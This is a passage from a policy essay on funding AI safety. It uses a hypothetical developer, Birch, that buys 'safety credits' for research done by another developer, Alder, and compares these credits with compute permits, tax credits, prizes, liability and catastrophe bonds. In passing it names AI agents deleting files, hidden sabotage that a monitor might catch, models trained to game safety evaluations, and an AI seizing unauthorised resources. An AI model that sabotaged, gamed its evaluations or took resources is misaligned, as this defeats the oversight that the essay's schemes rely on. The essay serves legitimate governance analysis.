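An AI company could face a similar choice. If two more months of testing would cost Birch $40 million in sales, buying ten credits for $1.5 million would be much cheaper. How credits affected Birch's own safety work would depend on what it would have promised without them, as Lauer and colleagues point out for climate targets. If Birch had already committed to a fixed amount of safety work, credits would replace some of its own. If it would have refused to commit to anything without the option of buying credits, they might increase the total amount of safety work.

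### Does a good deed excuse a bad one?

Panizza and colleagues attribute their result to moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after a good deed. Even without licensing, a company could prefer a cheap credit to an expensive cut. But licensing could add to the problem if managers who have paid for safety elsewhere feel entitled to take more risks.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an eight-week experiment on showering at a German youth hostel. Guests who were told that the hostel offset its emissions consumed 5.4% to 15.5% more when they showered than guests who weren't told. Those who also saw a live reading of their consumption did not consume more.

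Experiments on moral licensing in general give mixed results. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 of them, with 21,770 participants. In a typical experiment, some participants first do or remember something good, and then everyone makes a choice, such as whether to cheat or give to charity. The good deed made later behaviour worse by 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, when other people could see the choices, and by 0.13 when nobody was watching. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published more often, reduced these effects to 0.51 and about zero.

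The average effect is therefore very uncertain. Earlier reviews put it between 0.18 and 0.32, according to *Licensing via Credentials*, but corrections for publication bias lowered it to 0.18 or −0.05, depending on the method. Rotella and colleagues also compared different experiments, so those with an audience may have differed in other ways. *Click Green, Choose Greener* (2024) reports some evidence of the opposite effect. In its two experiments with imagined purchases, some shoppers who paid for an offset before choosing a product then chose greener ones.

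None of this research establishes how companies behave. But if licensing depends on an audience, safety credits are likely to encourage it, because many companies would buy them to be seen doing good. The hostel's live readings suggest that keeping the buyer's own record visible could be a partial remedy. Carbon Market Watch's *The weak link* similarly recommends that companies account for carbon credits separately from their own emissions cuts. Birch could publish its models' test results alongside the research it paid for, without combining them into one score.

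### What the law says about offset claims

The European Union has banned many compensation claims since 27 September 2026, when Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, began to apply. The directive restricts "carbon neutral" claims based solely on offsetting (Ferry Shipping News, *EU Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*). A company may not use offsets, even high-quality ones, to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions. The directive's preamble still allows companies to advertise their investments in carbon credit projects if they don't mislead anyone, which leaves room for contribution claims.

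Enforcement will probably be uneven at first, because a directive works through national laws and many governments were late in adopting them. According to Mondaq, the European Commission began legal proceedings against 20 of the 27 member states for missing the March deadline. Several still hadn't finished adopting their laws when the law firm CMS (2026) updated its tracker on 29 September. Companies also have no clear way to prove that an environmental claim is true, though they can no longer make unfounded ones, as Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*.

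Courts had already begun to restrict such claims. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised its production as "climate neutral". The court held that the advertisement itself had to explain whether Katjes had cut its emissions or paid for offsets, because readers could take the phrase to mean either. In August 2025, a Frankfurt court stopped Apple from advertising a watch as "CO2-neutral" in Germany, partly because leases on three quarters of the forest land behind the offsets ran only until 2029. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the campaign group that brought the Apple case, says in *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* that the directive confirms the German courts' approach. In the United States, the lawsuit *Berrin v. Delta Air Lines* challenged Delta's claim to be the "world's first carbon neutral airline".

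Many buyers now avoid publicity. Trellis cites an analysis in which more than 55% of the credits retired on the spot market over three years had anonymous buyers. A company that says nothing about its credits can't mislead customers about them, but outsiders can't check whether it is using them as an excuse to do less itself.

### Safety claims and permission to launch

The EU's new rules cover environmental claims, so they wouldn't stop Birch from calling a model "risk-neutral". The older consumer law they amend might stop it, because that law forbids companies from misleading consumers about a product's risks.

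American authorities are already using consumer-protection law to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The FTC doesn't need a new AI law because it is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It has not announced any finding against either company.

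Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. If a court can decide whether a chatbot was as safe as its maker said, it could also ask Birch to justify a claim that ten credits had cancelled a model's risk.

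But consumer law would do much less about credits that change which models a company releases. Suppose Birch advertises that it paid for 10,000 hours of safety research, and releases the same model after the same tests as it would have without credits. The advertisement does harm only if it leads people to trust the model too much, perhaps by giving an agent access to files it shouldn't have. Now suppose a regulator, or Birch's own safety policy, lets Birch release a model that failed a test in exchange for ten credits. Customers then get a riskier model, even if every credit is real and Birch never mentions them.

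A law against deception can hardly prevent this, because Birch may not have deceived anyone. The registry could state on each certificate that the buyer may report the credit as a contribution but not use it to meet a condition for release. That would make the credits less valuable to Birch, and a regulator could still accept them.

### Can money make up for a catastrophe?

People concerned about AI have debated whether employees of AI companies should donate part of their salaries to safety causes to make up for helping to build more powerful models. Some think that no payment could offset a contribution to a catastrophe. Even people who like the idea don't know whether the right donation would be 1% of a salary or 200%.

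Critics compare this to letting people offset murder. Someone who pays to save two strangers still has no right to kill a third person. The comparison is imperfect because a murderer's donation doesn't help the victim, whereas a global catastrophe would threaten everyone, so each person would be safer if Alder's monitor lowered their risk by more than Birch's model raised it. The objection is strongest when nobody can show that the reduction is larger and nobody would survive to correct a mistake, and both could be true of the worst AI catastrophes.

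Critics also worry that the harm and the offset may depend on the same mistaken belief. An employee who joins an AI company because they trust its approach to safety will probably donate to groups that share that approach. If the approach is wrong, the donation won't offset the harm from the job and may add to it. Birch would have the same problem if it bought only research that fitted its own view of what is dangerous.

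Supporters reply that funding safety is still better than not funding it. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 5%, Birch's new model would add one percentage point, and the monitor would remove 0.3 points:

| | Birch doesn't fund the monitor | Birch funds the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Birch doesn't launch | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Birch launches | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Funding the monitor lowers the risk whether or not Birch launches, so the supporters are right about the payment. But the risk is still higher if Birch launches and pays than if it does neither, so the payment doesn't justify the launch.

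Credits can also make a launch more likely. Suppose Birch has a 50% chance of launching without credits, which adds 0.5 points of risk on average. With credits, which Birch buys only if it launches, each launch adds 0.7 points instead of one. If credits raise the chance of a launch to 80%, the average added risk is 0.56 points, and the public is worse off even though the monitor works. Credits reduce risk only if the chance of a launch stays below about 71%. This problem would disappear if Birch had to pay for the monitor whether or not it launched, and got no permission in return.

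## Compute permits, tax credits and prizes

A government could pay for Alder's monitor directly, through a tax credit or a prize, without giving Birch permission to do anything in return. It could also ration the computing power that dangerous models need. Each of these instruments depends on a measurement, and they differ in who loses when that measurement is wrong.

| Instrument | What someone must measure | Does it need a baseline? | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
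|---|---|---|---|
| Compute permits weighted by safety | Compute, and how safe each developer is | No | The public if a rating is too generous, the developer if it is too harsh |
| Plain compute cap | Compute | No | The public if the cap is too loose, developers and their customers if it is too tight |
| Tax credit | Spending on safety research | Yes, usually last year's spending | Taxpayers |
| Prize | Whether a stated result has been reached | No | Whoever funds the prize |
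| Preference in government purchasing | How safe each bidder is | No | The government, and safer bidders who lose the contract |

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal of February 2026 starts with compute because cloud providers already log and bill it by the hour. A regulator would issue tradable permits up to a cap on the compute for high-stakes training runs. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying. The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on how well its safeguards did in independent evaluations:

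permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

A developer that wants to use 10 units of compute needs 15 permits if its multiplier is 1.5, but only 8 if it is 0.8. If a permit costs $50 million, the better rating saves $350 million.

A developer could earn that saving by making its models safer, or by training them on the evaluators' tests. If it chose and paid the evaluators, it could also look for lenient ones. The scheme needs no baseline, but setting the multiplier still requires a reliable measure of safety. Giving one company a multiplier of 1.5 and another 0.8 implies that a unit of compute is almost twice as dangerous at the first as at the second, and nobody knows how to estimate such a ratio.

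Generous ratings would also loosen the cap. With 100 permits and an average multiplier of 1, developers can use 100 units of compute. If the average falls to 0.8, they can use 125 without any new permits. That is fine if the safeguards really have improved by that much. To stop the ratings from drifting, the regulator could adjust them so that they always average 1. But then the industry would gain nothing by becoming safer, because one developer's rating could improve only if another's got worse.

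Christoph compares the permits to bank capital rules, which make banks fund riskier loans with more of their own money, and argues that an imperfect price on risk is better than none. Banks also have a reason to rate their loans as safer than they are. But some borrowers default every year, so regulators can check whether loans rated as safe were repaid. Regulators could check ratings of AI developers the same way for common harms, such as agents deleting files, but not for catastrophes.

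Trading creates a further problem because a cap on total compute doesn't limit the size of any one model. If five developers get 20 units each and one of them buys 40 more, it can train a model with three times as much compute as before. Christoph counts it as an advantage that trading moves scarce compute to its most valuable uses, but the most valuable use may well be training the most powerful model, which could also be the most dangerous one. A regulator worried about that would need to cap the compute for each training run as well as the total.

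### Caps without a safety rating

A plain cap on compute avoids the multiplier. "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, relies heavily on limiting compute. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

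Plan A lets companies trade under its compute cap. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cap-and-trade system that limits compute growth to one doubling a year and uses the proceeds to fund a citizens' dividend. But the plan relies on other rules for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would set a common ceiling on what AI models may be able to do and raise it together. Nearly all AI chips would be in data centres that both sides could inspect. The planners think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that verification equipment would add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

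Inspectors would have to count chips and test whether a model was above the ceiling, but not judge how much safer one company was than another. A developer therefore couldn't save $350 million by impressing an evaluator.

The simplest cap is a limit on training that companies cannot pay to exceed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it and admit that the political will doesn't exist.

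A cap that is too loose exposes the public to extra risk, and one that is too tight delays useful work the missing models would have done, such as finding new medicines. Either mistake can do great harm, but a regulator can at least see the total and change it, as European regulators did after issuing too many carbon permits.

Revenue from permit auctions could make a government reluctant to tighten the cap. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on auditors and AI infrastructure in poorer countries, and Plan A would pay it to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in its survey of ways to share the income from AI. Voters who received a permit dividend might resist a cut in the number of permits for sale. But a smaller supply would also raise the price, so the revenue wouldn't necessarily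 fall.

80,000 Hours lists a more modest rule among the steps governments could take now. It would require developers to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. To enforce this, an inspector would have to know what each chip was doing, which is harder than counting chips. The rule could also limit safety research, which would come out of the same 20%. If regulators exempted safety research, they would have to define it, and companies would have an incentive to stretch the definition.

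### Allowances for efficient computing

Bornstein and Bedi's allowances have a different purpose. They want AI companies to use less electricity, and academics and small companies to be able to compete with large ones. Their scheme leaves training alone, because they fear that a cap on it would harm research. It covers the power that companies use to run their models for customers. The government gives each company free allowances, which it can use, save or sell:

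allowances = amount of computation × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

If the benchmark is one unit of power per operation and the adjustment factor is 1, a company that performs 100 operations gets 100 allowances. If it has efficient chips and needs only 80 allowances, it can sell the other 20 to a company that needs 120.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that in their model a company will do less computation when allowances have a price. It chooses

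x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

where x is the amount of computation, a is what an operation costs to run, b is the price of an allowance for it, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. If k is 1 and the allowance price adds 21% to running costs, the company cuts its computation by about 9%.

The proof treats the number of allowances as fixed, but under the first formula that number rises with the company's own computation. If a company that exactly meets the benchmark doubles its computation, it will need twice as many allowances but also receive twice as many, perhaps after a delay. It therefore has little reason to compute less, although it still has a reason to use less power per operation. Total computation can keep growing, the weakness that Bornstein and Bedi themselves identify in credit schemes without a cap.

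This may be a good way to save electricity, but it isn't a safety policy, because a company with efficient chips and unsafe models would have allowances to sell. A government could change that through the adjustment factor, which Bornstein and Bedi suggest lowering for companies that broke the scheme's rules the year before. If the government also lowered it for unsafe companies, it would work as a risk multiplier.

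### Split training runs and better algorithms

Compute is easier to measure than safety, but regulators still have to decide which compute to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, and leave out test runs and later improvements.

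Suppose a regulator requires permits for any training run above 10 units of compute. A developer that needs 12 could train a model with 6 units, save it, and later continue with another 6. If the regulator counts each run separately, the developer needs no permits. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this by adding up the compute used for all activities meant to improve a model before release, including later fine-tuning and the creation of artificial training data.

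Another loophole is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This usually takes much less compute than training from scratch. If a developer uses 50 units of compute to train a private model and 5 to distill it into a product, it could report only 5. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute the developer uses to produce the final system, which would bring the total to 55. The full amount is harder to count when the stronger model belongs to another company, perhaps in another country.

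A cap on all AI chips is less exposed to these tricks, because splitting a run in two doesn't reduce the number of chip-hours. It would also cover the compute companies use to run finished models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that this is increasingly important because the abilities and risks of AI systems now depend partly on how much compute runs them and on the software around them. A rule based only on training compute could soon be out of date.

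Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let developers get the same abilities from less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only 100 units of compute to do what took 1,600 at the start. To hold abilities constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by about 60% every year. The estimate predates the current generation of models, so the rate may now be quite different.

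Commenters on AI Futures Project's plan disagree about how far algorithmic progress would undermine limits on compute. One argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. That commenter wants to restrict the publication of AI research. Others reply that Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and one of them estimates that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, but nobody gives much evidence for the estimate.

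Even supporters of Plan A expect control over compute to weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, rival countries won't be able to verify an agreement, because anyone could hide a few machines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, consumer chips could also become a problem if their production grew to about twice today's level, and the planners might then extend cap-and-trade to them or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI.

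Compute is probably best used to choose which developers need closer attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls it the most suitable measure for a first filter, but an imperfect proxy for risk. A cap on compute can allow more time for safety research, but it doesn't fund that research.

### A tax credit for safety research

Tax credits would pay for it. The advocacy group ARI wants developers of frontier models to get back a quarter of what they spend on qualifying safety and security research:

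tax credit = 25% × qualifying spending

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the proposal with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel calls a quarter of that spending, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, but an exemption is not the same as a credit. A $10 million credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income would save it only $2.1 million at the US corporate tax rate of 21%, or about 5% of what the research cost. Congress would have to choose between them, and the exemption would probably change very little.

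To qualify, a developer would have to publish its findings, with exceptions for security, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Its qualifying spending would also have to exceed the previous year's, so that the credit wouldn't pay for research companies already do. ARI would let the credit expire after ten years so that Congress would have to review it.

The last condition is a weak baseline. If Matrix spent $40 million last year, it gets nothing for spending the same this year, but spending $40.1 million earns it a credit on the whole amount, as in Haykel's example. The extra $100,000 of research therefore brings in about $10 million. Fast-growing companies would pass the test without trying. Matrix could also label as little work as possible as safety research in the year before the credit starts, then move existing work on data privacy into that category and report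 an increase without hiring anyone.

Congress could instead pay only for the increase in spending over the previous year. Suppose Matrix spent $30 million last year, would have spent $40 million this year anyway, and spends $44 million because of the credit. A 25% credit on all its spending would cost taxpayers $11 million for $4 million of new research, while a credit on the increase would cost $3.5 million. But each extra dollar Matrix spends this year also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so it earns 25 cents now and loses 25 cents of next year's credit, which almost cancels the incentive.

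Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose a broader set of tax rules. They say that for every dollar AI companies spend on safety, tens or even hundreds go into making models more capable. They would offer one tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy safe AI products, and would take back tax benefits from developers that turn out to be unsafe. Taking back benefits is useful because it moves some of the cost of a mistake from taxpayers to the company. An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included rising tax penalties for companies that didn't comply, with the money going to public safety research.

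Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Arbel stresses that drug companies weren't short of money before the law either, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. But the law also protected each new drug from competing versions for seven years, so the tax credit alone doesn't explain the approvals. Rare diseases are also easier to define than safety research, because officials can count the patients.

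The credit for customers could reach foreign developers, since they want to sell to Americans. Arbel suggests a tax reduction of perhaps 10% of the price of using a certified model. If customers were already spending $1 billion a year on models that met the standard, the government would lose $100 million a year even if no model became safer. The discount would also lead customers to run more AI agents. A demanding certificate, revised at least once a year as Arbel proposes, would reduce the waste, but its value would depend on the tests used to award it.

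### How much of the research would be real

Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to tell from other research, but doubts that companies would go to great lengths to exploit a modest subsidy. They already have plenty of money for making models more capable, and a scandal would cost them more than the credit was worth. This seems too optimistic, because a company can claim a credit for work it was going to do anyway just by having an accountant put the work under a different heading.

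Chinese companies relabelled other costs as research when research spending began to affect their tax rate. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues studied the programme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). From 2008, companies that qualified as high-tech paid 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. One condition was a minimum level of research spending, which ranged from 3% of sales for large companies to 6% for small ones. For a company with sales of 100 million yuan, the minimum was 4 million. If it made a profit of 10 million and spent only 3 million on research, it could save 1 million in tax by reporting 1 million of office costs as research.

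Many companies reported research spending just above the minimum. Their other administrative costs dropped suddenly at the same point, as one would expect if they had reported office costs as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the reported research was relabelled spending. The rest was real, and it made companies more productive.

British evidence also suggests that tax relief can increase real research. In 2008 the government raised the asset limit for its more generous research relief from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Elias Einiö and colleagues compared companies just below and just above the new limit. Those just below it did more research and obtained more patents, and the effect lasted for years. The additional patents are important evidence that the research was real, because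 a company can't get a patent by relabelling office costs as research.

A credit for AI safety research would therefore probably pay for some real work and a good deal of relabelling. The relabelling could easily be worse than in China, since much of what AI developers do has some connection with safety, and ARI's eight broad research areas would make relabelling easier. There is also no good equivalent of the patent test. Developers would have to publish their findings, but publication can't show whether they would have done the research without the credit. A shorter list, limited to work that mostly benefits outsiders, would waste less money.

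Haykel mentions in a footnote that developers without profits, which have no tax bill to reduce, could be allowed to trade their tax credits. A small developer that earned a $10 million credit might sell it to a bank for $9 million, and the bank would pay $10 million less in tax. This comes close to a tradable safety credit, except that the buyer would get a lower tax bill and no permission to skip safety work.

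### Prizes for stated results

A prize pays for a result and leaves the method to the competitors. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose that the European Union set a series of safety milestones. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive a sum announced in advance, and everyone could then compete for the next one. Companies, universities and other institutions could take part. Economists call prizes "pull" funding, as opposed to "push" funding such as research grants, which pays for the work whether or not it succeeds.

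A prize's funder doesn't need to know what a developer planned, spent or achieved the year before, so there is no baseline for a competitor to raise. But someone must describe the result precisely enough to test it. Rehse and colleagues warn that if a prize rewarded avoiding certain words, developers would train their models to avoid them, and the models would still produce harmful content in other ways. They recommend that one group of people try to make each model misbehave and another group judge whether it did.

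The rules must also require the model to be useful, because a model that never answers would be the safest. To measure usefulness, Rehse and colleagues recommend public rankings such as Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then Arena), which they considered hard to game. But a few months later, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had not released did well there, so a prize would have to be based on the model that customers get.

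Rehse and colleagues' example of a milestone is factual accuracy. This may be a poor choice, because customers already pay for accurate models and new models tend to be more accurate anyway. A prize for it could reward a developer for something it was about to do. The funder still has to guess what would happen without the prize, but only once, when it chooses the milestone, so competitors can't increase their payment by changing that guess later. A better milestone might be a monitor that catches 95% of hidden sabotage in a private test, works on several companies' agents, and is free for anyone to use.

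The size of the prize determines how many teams compete. Suppose it is $50 million, each team needs to spend $15 million, and all have the same chance of winning. With three teams, each can expect to win about $16.7 million on average, which is enough to justify competing. A fourth team would lower the average to $12.5 million, less than it would spend, so it should stay out. Two of the three teams will still get nothing, a loss that a rich developer can absorb more easily than a university. But if nobody knows which method will work, it may be worth having three teams try different ones.

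To set the amount, Rehse and colleagues would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest prize they would compete for. To discourage them from asking for too much, the survey would also ask how much each developer would pay for AI chips, and then offer it chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar prize. Developers with expensive plans probably need larger prizes and also value chips more, so a developer that exaggerated would be matched with one of these and offered chips at too high a price. Rehse and colleagues admit that developers might not understand the system, or might collude to push prizes up. Collusion would be fairly easy with only a few frontier developers.

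A funder can keep its prize money if nobody reaches a well-defined milestone, but it wastes the money if someone reaches a milestone that turns out to have little to do with safety. Prizes therefore suit tools that can be tested now. Nobody can write a testable milestone for "a lower chance of catastrophe", and a prize for the nearest available test would have that test's weaknesses.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if their model had caused no safety problems. This would require a definition of a safety problem and a way to detect one, but no baseline or score. A $100 million deposit would give a company a strong reason to prevent common accidents but little reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, since a 0.1% chance of losing the deposit is an expected loss of only $100,000.

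### Medals, royalties and government contracts

Some rewards cost the government very little. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, modelled on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award. A study commissioned by the agency that runs the Baldrige award put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Another precedent is a US workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, mostly because it admits only workplaces that already have good safety records. Arbel also argues that prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim. That may be true of other researchers' respect, but less so of a high rank on the public leaderboard that Arbel proposes.

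Arbel also suggests letting a company patent a safety method and requiring it to license the method to competitors for a modest royalty. The company would then earn money only if others found the method useful, and no official would have to estimate its value. But even a small royalty discourages some competitors from using the method, and the owner might never find out that a rival had used a patented training method in private.

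Governments can also favour safer companies when they buy AI systems. For example, an agency might treat a bid from a company with a good safety record as 5% lower than it is. A $100 million bid would then count as $95 million and beat a rival's $97 million, so the agency would pay $3 million more for a safer system. The agency doesn't need a baseline, because it is only comparing the bidders with each other. But if the safety record is wrong, the agency will have paid more for a system that may be less safe, and its own staff will be using that system.

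Such a preference influences only companies that want government contracts, though Arbel thinks federal purchasing matters even to the leading developers. The preference could also help create better tests, because an agency about to spend $100 million has a reason to examine the product carefully, unlike a company that buys credits only to satisfy a rule.

### What a mistake costs

All of these payments can fail, but a failed subsidy does less damage than a failed offset. Suppose a government pays for N units of safety work, and a share q of them are real and additional. Then

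change in safety work with a subsidy = q × N

If companies use the same N units as offsets, they also skip N units of their own work:

change in safety work with an offset = q × N − N

For 100 units, the results are:

| Share that is real and additional | Subsidy | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −100 |
| 16% | +16 | −84 |
| 50% | +50 | −50 |
| 100% | +100 | 0 |

A subsidy increases the total amount of safety work unless companies would have done all of the subsidized work anyway, while an offset can at best leave the total unchanged. If 84% of a $100 million subsidy goes to work that companies would have done anyway, taxpayers waste $84 million, but the public still gets $16 million of additional safety work.

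Subsidies could do some harm. A developer that gets $10 million for research it had already planned has $10 million more to spend on something else, perhaps a more powerful model. Some safety research also makes models more capable. But $10 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, and the developer would still have to meet all its own safety obligations.

A wrong rating in Christoph's scheme is closer to a failed offset. A developer that deserves a multiplier of 1.5 needs 15 permits to use 10 units of compute. If evaluators mistakenly give it 0.8, it can use 18.75 units with the same permits, so an error about its safeguards lets a risky company train with almost twice as much compute.

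A government could avoid this by rationing compute without any safety discount and spending the money from selling permits on safety research. Ten permits at $50 million each would raise $500 million. If companies claimed a quarter of that by relabelling ordinary work, the government would waste $125 million, but no developer could train a larger model as a result.

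## Liability, insurance and mandatory rules

A government can also use liability, which lets each company decide how much safety work to do but makes it pay for the harm it causes. If one of Birch's agents deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can sue, and a court can make Birch pay for the loss. Nobody has to estimate how many hours Birch would otherwise have spent on safety research.

A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to buy any safeguard for which

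reduction in expected damages > cost of the safeguard

If Birch has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, its expected damages are $20 million a year. A monitor that lowers the chance to 0.5% cuts expected damages by $15 million a year, so Birch will pay $10 million a year for it. If its engineers know a cheaper way to prevent the accident, they can use that instead, without asking a registry whether it qualifies.

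Courts still have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the company's mistake, but they are judging one past event and can examine logs and witnesses. In many cases they must also decide whether the company was careless. Under strict liability they don't have to, because the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

### Where liability runs out

Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm once the harm exceeds what the company owns. For example, a developer might be able to pay at most $1 trillion and have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $16 trillion disaster, as costly as the coronavirus pandemic was for the United States. The expected harm would be $16 billion a year, but the company would expect to pay only $1 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk would be worth $8 billion a year to the public but only $500 million to the company,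 so the company wouldn't buy it for $2 billion a year.

Harm from AI can also be hard to trace. A bank that loses money to hackers may never learn which model wrote the attack, let alone which safeguard failed. If victims can trace only one attack in four, the developer pays for about a quarter of the damage and has about a quarter of the incentive to prevent it. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no working courts or nobody left to sue.

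Lawsuits are also a poor way to learn from accidents. Dattani (2026) argues in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are slow and ill-equipped for AI cases, and that most cases end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

One proposed fix, from Weil (2026) in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is for courts to award extra damages when a developer nearly causes a catastrophe, set high enough to make up for the harm it couldn't pay for in an actual catastrophe. Suppose a reckless practice has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the $16 trillion disaster. The company would leave $15 trillion of the damage unpaid, which is an expected $15 billion, so the court would have to charge it $150 billion for a near miss. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the right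 charge would be $15 billion. The court would therefore have to estimate the same tiny probability that a credit registry can't estimate.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's remedy is shared residual liability. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. If a company that can pay only $1 trillion causes a $3 trillion disaster, its rivals would owe the remaining $2 trillion. A rival that accounts for half of the rivals' combined riskiness would owe $1 trillion, and one that accounts for a fifth would owe $400 billion.

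Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness with a formula that includes its compute, model size and AI revenue. These figures are fairly easy to check, but they mostly measure company size. Unless the formula also included safeguards, a developer that built an excellent monitor would owe the same share as before.

The scheme could encourage recklessness, since each company would know that others would help cover its liability. To limit this, rivals would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. But bankruptcy could be dangerous if the company was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful buyer took over its staff and technology. Friedman therefore considers other triggers for payment, such as any judgment above a fixed sum. The rivals' money could then be a loan that the responsible company had to repay.

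Shared liability gives companies a reason to help one another. If Alder might have to pay for a disaster at Birch, it has a reason to give Birch its monitor for free, and to complain if Birch doesn't use it. The United States already does something similar with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an accident at one reactor can lead to charges for every licensed reactor.

However, an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of every AI company, so the rivals would face their largest bills when they were least able to pay them. Even in good times, the whole industry might not be able to cover $16 trillion. And if courts rarely found the first company liable, its rivals would rarely have to pay.

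### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Catastrophe bonds raise money for damages before a disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, adapts them to AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, and investors would put in, say, $100 million, which the entity would keep in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, some or all of the $100 million would go towards the damages, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise they would get all their money back at the end of the bond's term.

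Investors want much more than their average loss in return for taking a risk they don't understand well. The proposal calculates the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

With an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10% to 14%. The developer would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover. Existing catastrophe bonds have multiples of roughly 2 to 5, and the multiples are highest for new or poorly understood risks.

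The condition for payment, called the trigger, could take several forms. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but someone would have to define the event before one had ever happened. Paying once industry-wide losses pass a certain total avoids disputes over blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

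A developer's safety would affect the price of its cover through a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safeguards. On $100 million of cover, a 14% coupon costs $4 million a year more than a 10% coupon. That difference won't change much at a company that already spends hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

The market would also start small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.4% of the cost of Hurricane Katrina. According to the proposal, mandates and growing confidence could raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would help pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack, but not from a pandemic.

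The index would rely on the same evaluations as safety credits, and developers could train their models to do well on them. Unlike a carbon registry, investors would at least lose money if the index was too generous. But they might take a long time to find out, since even with a 2% chance of a loss each year, ten years will probably pass without one.

### An insurer owned by the developers

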